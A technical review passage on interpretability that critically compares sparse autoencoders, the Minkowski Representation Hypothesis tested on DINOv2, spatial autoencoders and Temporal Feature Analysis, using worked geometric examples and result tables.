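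| People can say what the atoms stand for | Automated interpretability and sparse probing, compared with random baselines | Whether the model learned the concept or the text supplied it |
| The model stores and uses information in this form | Loss recovered, ablation damage and targeted edits | Whether a different dictionary would do as well |

Loss recovered is weaker evidence for the last claim than it seems, because it depends only on the reconstruction x̂. Two dictionaries with entirely different atoms get the same score if they produce the same reconstructions. Ablation and editing test individual latents, but the result also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because removing one atom can expose a component that another atom had cancelled.

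## Would another model of activations fit better?

Sparse coding combines several assumptions, and a rival model can drop one and keep the rest. Subspace-aware autoencoders let a concept have several dimensions, and a separate dense term lets some concepts be common. A third proposal replaces unbounded directions with bounded regions, and a fourth keeps the directions but relates each token's code to the codes around it.

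### Concepts as regions

Fel and colleagues proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis (MRH) after finding that their DINOv2 dictionary was coherent and partly dense. Its building blocks are archetypes, points in activation space that stand for clear cases such as "rabbit" or "fox". The archetypes fall into groups called tiles, for instance one tile for kinds of animal and another for colours. An activation mixes the archetypes within each tile it uses, then adds the mixtures together:

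x = Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈Tᵢ} zⱼaⱼ, with zⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ_{j∈Tᵢ} zⱼ = 1 for each i in S.

Here aⱼ is an archetype, Tᵢ is a tile, and S is the small set of tiles in use. The possible mixtures within a tile form the convex hull of its archetypes. The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other, hence the name.

Under the MRH, an activation is still a non-negative sum of atoms, so the MRH differs from the LRH in the conditions it places on that sum. The weights within a tile add up to 1, so no coefficient can grow without limit. Only a few tiles are active at once, but all the archetypes in an active tile may have positive weights. Archetypes can also point in similar directions.

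The MRH, unlike the LRH, therefore allows a patch's horizontal position to be a mixture of a "left" and a "right" archetype, which makes position active on every patch. The two archetypes point in opposite directions from their midpoint, like the antipodal atoms in the fitted dictionary. The idea that a concept is a convex region comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who argued that if two objects belong to a category, so does everything on the straight line between them.

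### Two triangles

Put six archetypes in a plane, three for animals and three for fur colours:

rabbit (1, 1), fox (3, 1), cat (1, 3);
brown (2, 2), white (0, 2), black (2, 0).

An animal that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter fox contributes (1.5, 1). Fur halfway between brown and white contributes (1, 2), so the activation is (2.5, 3). The possible sums fill a hexagon with corners at (5, 3), (3, 5), (1, 5), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (5, 1).

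A pure rabbit can have any fur colour, so "rabbit" corresponds to the triangle with corners (3, 3), (1, 3) and (3, 1), not to a direction along which an activation becomes increasingly rabbit-like. Doubling the activation for a black rabbit, (3, 1), gives (6, 2), which lies outside the hexagon and matches no mixture.

The edit that produces a rabbit also depends on the starting point. A black fox at (5, 1) becomes a black rabbit by moving (−2, 0), while a white cat at (1, 5) becomes a white rabbit by moving (0, −2). In a sparse code, switching off "fox" or "cat" and switching on "rabbit" can make the same edits, but adding one fixed "rabbit" direction cannot.

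Two dimensions are too few for these six archetypes, since (3, 3) could be a brown rabbit, a white fox or a black cat. If the triangles lay in separate planes of a four-dimensional space, each activation would have only one set of weights.

### Do attention heads produce such regions?

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of "value" vectors, one for each token in the image. A softmax computes the weights, so they are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. A linear map then carries this output into the residual stream, where it is a weighted average of the mapped value vectors with the same weights. The outputs of all the heads add up, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' mapped convex hulls.

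This derivation is correct for a single attention block, but it doesn't establish the MRH for a whole layer. The value vectors come from the current image, so the convex hulls change with each image, whereas the hypothesis requires one collection of archetypes for the whole activation space. The residual stream also contains the block's input and the outputs of the MLPs, which are not weighted averages of this kind. Normalisation then rescales each token by a different amount.

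Fel and colleagues also prove that a head can reach every point of its convex hull if it can produce any pattern of weights. DINOv2 doesn't meet this condition, because each head in a vision transformer of this size compares tokens in 64 dimensions, which is too few to set the scores of 261 tokens independently. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a head might still reach the whole hull.

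The two hypotheses also coincide in one limiting case. As attention concentrates on a single token, each head's output approaches that token's value vector. If the value vectors were the same for every image, the sum over heads would be a sparse code with one active atom per head.

### The shape of a single image

Fel and colleagues also studied the activations without a dictionary. Position information spans many dimensions in DINOv2's early layers but only two in its last layers, so the model seems to go from encoding each location separately to keeping only rough coordinates.

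The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the patches of one image at a time, and a few components explained most of the variance. When they coloured each patch by its first three components, the colours changed smoothly within objects and often shifted at their outlines. Position corresponded mainly to the third and fifth components, so it was not the main source of the pattern. In a picture of a rabbit, the smooth pattern remained after they removed the directions that encode position. In five photographs of snow leopards, the animals lined up in one shared set of components.

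Sparse coding can account for most of this. If the patches of an image use 15 atoms between them, their activations span at most 15 dimensions. If the coefficients change gradually from patch to patch, the coloured map will be smooth. Fel and colleagues point out that principal component analysis cannot create curvature because it is linear. But it can hide jumps, because a map of three components leaves out every difference along the others.

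### Three direct tests

Fel and colleagues then tested the MRH on the last layer of DINOv2 in three ways, and they describe the results as preliminary.

They first compared two kinds of path between activations. Straight lines soon moved away from the data, while paths that stepped from one activation to a near neighbour stayed close. They count this as support, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in the hexagon. The straight-line result is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which activations fill the whole sum. It could fit a version in which different inputs use different tiles, so that the activations fill a union of several sums. It also fits sparse coding, since the midpoint between two codes with 8 active atoms each can have 16. The stepped paths are uninformative because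 every step lands on a real activation.

The next test used archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman published in 1994. This method rebuilds each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which are themselves weighted averages of data points. With about 10 archetypes per image, it had a lower reconstruction error than the sparse autoencoder.

This comparison favours archetypal analysis, which fits 10 new archetypes to each image, while the autoencoder must use the same 32,000 atoms for every image. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around a centre, so the first nine principal components of the same image would do at least as well without assuming convexity. The low error mainly confirms that a single image's activations vary along few dimensions. It would support convexity if it were close to the error of those nine components, but Fel and colleagues compare it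 only with the autoencoder. The method also uses only one tile, so it doesn't test whether activations are sums of several.

In the last test, they clustered the archetypes by how often they were active together, and the table of joint activity showed blocks. The MRH predicts this, but sorting a table by similarity tends to produce blocks even in noise, so the test needs a shuffled control. They did use one for the codes of their sparse autoencoder, and found no clear groups of atoms that were active together. This result doesn't support the MRH, though it may come from the sparsity limit, which discourages a code from using several related atoms at once.

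The MRH also predicts that steering an activation towards an archetype will strengthen the concept until the activation reaches the archetype, and that steering it further will weaken the concept. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why steering language models often stops working, or backfires, when the added vector is too long. They illustrate the prediction with a diagram but don't test it by steering DINOv2. Sparse coding can make a similar prediction if each coefficient has a normal range, because later layers weren't trained on values far above that range. A better test would steer activations that start at different distances from the archetype. Under the MRH, the best step size should be smaller for activations that start closer.

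### Is DINOv2 a special case?

DINOv2's training could favour archetypes. The model learns partly by scoring whole images against 128,000 learned prototypes and masked patches against another 128,000. A softmax turns each set of scores into weights that sum to 1. Fel and colleagues argue that this encourages activations that mix several prototypes.

However, the link is indirect, because the prototypes are compared with the 256-dimensional outputs of a small non-linear network, not with the activations themselves, and a convex region in one space need not be convex in the other. All three direct tests also used this one model. A model such as CLIP, which doesn't train on prototypes, would be a useful control. The regions should appear in CLIP too if attention creates them, but should be weaker or absent if they come from the prototypes.

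There is some evidence of convex regions in models trained without prototypes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work by Shai et al. and others on transformers that learned to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits tokens that depend on the current state. To predict the next token well, a network has to track how probable each state is. These probabilities add up to 1, so with three states they lie in a triangle, and the researchers found shapes of this kind in the residual stream. The convexity here comes from the quantity the network represents, and it's less clear that animals or colours in a photograph behave like probabilities.

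### Can the parts of a sum be identified?

Even if the MRH is true, the activations of one layer may not be enough to identify its tiles. The hexagon above is the sum of an animal triangle and a colour triangle. It is also the sum of the point (3, 3) and three line segments, each running from −1 to 1 times one of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The hexagon alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it contains two concepts with three clear cases each or three sliding scales.

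Fel and colleagues give a proof that such sums are generally not unique, but it wrongly treats every smaller convex set as a possible part of the sum. A triangle, for instance, can only be a sum of smaller triangles of the same shape, apart from shifts. Still, the hexagon shows that the parts can be ambiguous. Sparse coding has the same problem in general, though theorems such as Hillar and Sommer's give conditions under which the atoms are unique.

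Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the parts. This is practical because one can record each attention head's output separately. These recordings would identify what each head contributes, but a head may carry several concepts or share a concept with other heads.

### What a token-by-token loss leaves out

The other proposal starts from the training objective of sparse autoencoders. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this objective as Bayesian inference. If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian, minimising the squared error plus λ‖z‖₁ gives the most probable codes under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖z‖₁). The loss for a whole text is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product over tokens:

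p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖z_T‖₁).

A product of this kind means that the codes of different tokens are independent before one looks at the data.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, by Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, applies the argument to images. Shuffling the activations of an image's patches and their codes in the same way changes the order of the terms in the loss but not their values. The loss therefore does not depend on which patches were neighbours. If two atoms explain patches of grass about equally well, the loss is about the same whether one atom covers the whole lawn or the two alternate from patch to patch.

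The activations of neighbouring patches are not independent. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours in DINOv2 explain more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. They attribute gaps in some latents' activity in the middle of an object to the assumption that patches are independent.

Codes can still be dependent under a prior that treats them as independent. Neighbouring patches have similar activations, and the encoder applies the same rule to each, so their codes will often be similar too. The prior matters mainly where several codes fit an activation about equally well. The three conditions of the LRH describe one activation at a time, so they don't require independence between patches. One can therefore change the prior and keep sparse coding, as the spatial autoencoder does.

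### An autoencoder for neighbouring patches

The spatial autoencoder of Mencattini and colleagues splits the code of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ. The smooth part is for content that extends over several patches, such as a wall, and the local part is for exceptions, such as a thin pole in front of it. To the usual loss, it adds the penalty

(γ/2) [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²],

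where wᵢⱼ is positive for neighbouring patches and γ sets the strength. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the last two terms from adding up to less than zero.

With two patches and w = 1, κ is 2. Before multiplying by γ/2, the penalty for a latent active at strength 1 on both patches is 0 in the smooth part and 4 in the local part. For a latent active at strength 1 on just one patch, it is 1 in either part. The penalty therefore pushes shared content into the smooth part.

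The first encoder estimates the smooth code from the 12 nearest patches, without using the patch itself. A second encoder then encodes what the smooth part did not reconstruct. Each part has its own atoms, but the total numbers of atoms and active latents match those of the standard autoencoder.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested the spatial version on artificial images with known concepts, some in smooth blobs and others in small local patterns. They ran 300 comparisons for each of four sparsity rules. The spatial version recovered the concepts better in all 300 comparisons with TopK, all 300 with BatchTopK, 296 with JumpReLU and 257 with ReLU.

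However, in this test the spatial version received the smooth and local signals separately, while the standard autoencoder received only their sum. In a further experiment with TopK, a version with separate inputs but no spatial penalty beat the standard autoencoder in 98–99% of 159 settings. When both versions had separate inputs, the penalty improved the main recovery score in 96% of settings at its weakest strength and in 64% at its strongest. So the penalty does help, but the 288 wins also reflect the advantage of separate inputs.

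### Results on DINOv2

On real activations, the spatial version receives no such help. Mencattini and colleagues trained both versions on DINOv2 patches from ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have labelled every region, using 3,072 atoms. For each labelled class, they took the latent that matched its regions best and divided its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained on the activations. These are the results for TopK on images not used in training:

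| Active latents | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, spatial | Relative F1, standard | Relative F1, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 45.1% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| 32 | 78.1% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 63.0% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 61.1% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| 128 | 87.3% | 64.9% | 48.3% | 58.9% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 69.1% | 48.0% | 57.3% |

At equal L0, the spatial version matches the labelled classes better but reconstructs much worse. Most of its advantage disappears at equal reconstruction. When both versions explain 61.1% of the variance, the spatial one leads by 3 points but needs 64 active latents instead of 8. At about 70%, the scores are the same, but the spatial version uses 256 active latents and the standard one uses 16. With ReLU, when both explain 66.1% of the variance, the standard version scores higher, at 49.1% against 44.8%. But no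 standard TopK autoencoder in the table scores above 58.0%, so the spatial version does reach scores that lowering L0 alone did not.

Reconstruction worsens most in fine detail. The gap in variance explained rises from 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image to 0.37 for those that change fastest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are mostly in the slowly changing patterns. But the top 50 segmentation atoms that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 all respond to object outlines, which are narrow and change quickly. Such atoms score poorly when latents are judged by how well they fill a labelled region.

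The spatial version is also larger. By the dimensions in the paper, the attention layer in its TopK encoder adds about 7 million weights, while the whole standard autoencoder has 4.7 million. The extra weights probably aren't the main reason for its better F1. In a simpler spatial version that ignores neighbours when encoding, adding the penalty raised F1 by a median of 6.5 points. Replacing that encoder with the attention encoder added only about 2 more.

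Smoother codes do not reliably give better concepts. At a penalty 100 times the chosen strength, the codes followed the labelled regions more closely on a separate measure of coherence, but relative F1 fell far below its original level. At the chosen strength, the method also raised relative F1 on COCO-Stuff, another labelled set of photographs, by 1.4–7.1 points depending on the sparsity rule, without new tuning.

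### What the preceding text predicts

In language, the neighbours are the earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more and more dimensions as a text goes on, whereas the number of dimensions stayed flat for an artificial signal with constant statistics. A TopK autoencoder, however, allows the same number of active latents at the start of a text as at the end. This objection applies less to BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which let the number vary.

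They also found that the preceding 500 activations can explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this is automatic, because any 500 linearly independent vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B's, would explain about 22% of evenly spread noise. A single dominant direction shared by most activations would raise the figure. But the explained share also depends on the position in the text, which a model whose statistics are constant across positions would not predict.

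An alternative model, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two orthogonal parts. The predictable part is the projection of the current activation onto a direction that an attention module computes from earlier activations. A sparse code describes the rest, which is the new information. Only the new information has to be independent from token to token, and the predictable part need not be sparse.

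According to Lubana and colleagues, the predictable part follows the events in a story, moves smoothly through a dialogue, and reflects the correct reading of garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boats", where most readers first take "man" for a noun. Standard sparse autoencoders did poorly on the same tasks. The tasks all depend on context, so they favour a method that receives the context as a separate input.

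Standard autoencoders can also pick up slowly changing information. The context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma stay active over long stretches of text, although nothing in the training objective encourages this. Temporal Feature Analysis separates such information by design, but its drawback is that the same activation can have different codes depending on the preceding text.

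### A fair comparison

These models have been tested in very different ways. The MRH's evidence against sparse coding is the least direct, because its archetypes were fitted to the same tokens they had to reconstruct. Ten archetypes for each of ImageNet's 1.4 million photographs would come to about 11 billion numbers, compared with 25 million in the DINOv2 dictionary. A fair test would use one set of archetypes, learned from training images, to reconstruct new images, with as many non-zero weights as the sparse autoencoder has active latents. Fel and colleagues note that SpaDE, the distance-based encoder of Hindupur and colleagues, already builds activations as weighted averages of learned points shared by all images.

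The spatial autoencoder has passed a test on new images, but the artificial data used to test it always contained the spatial structure it assumes. Mencattini and colleagues' data generator has a setting that removes the tendency of smooth concepts to occupy adjacent patches, but they did not use it in their tests. If the autoencoder still found smooth concepts in data generated with that setting, some of the smoothness it finds in DINOv2 would come from the penalty.
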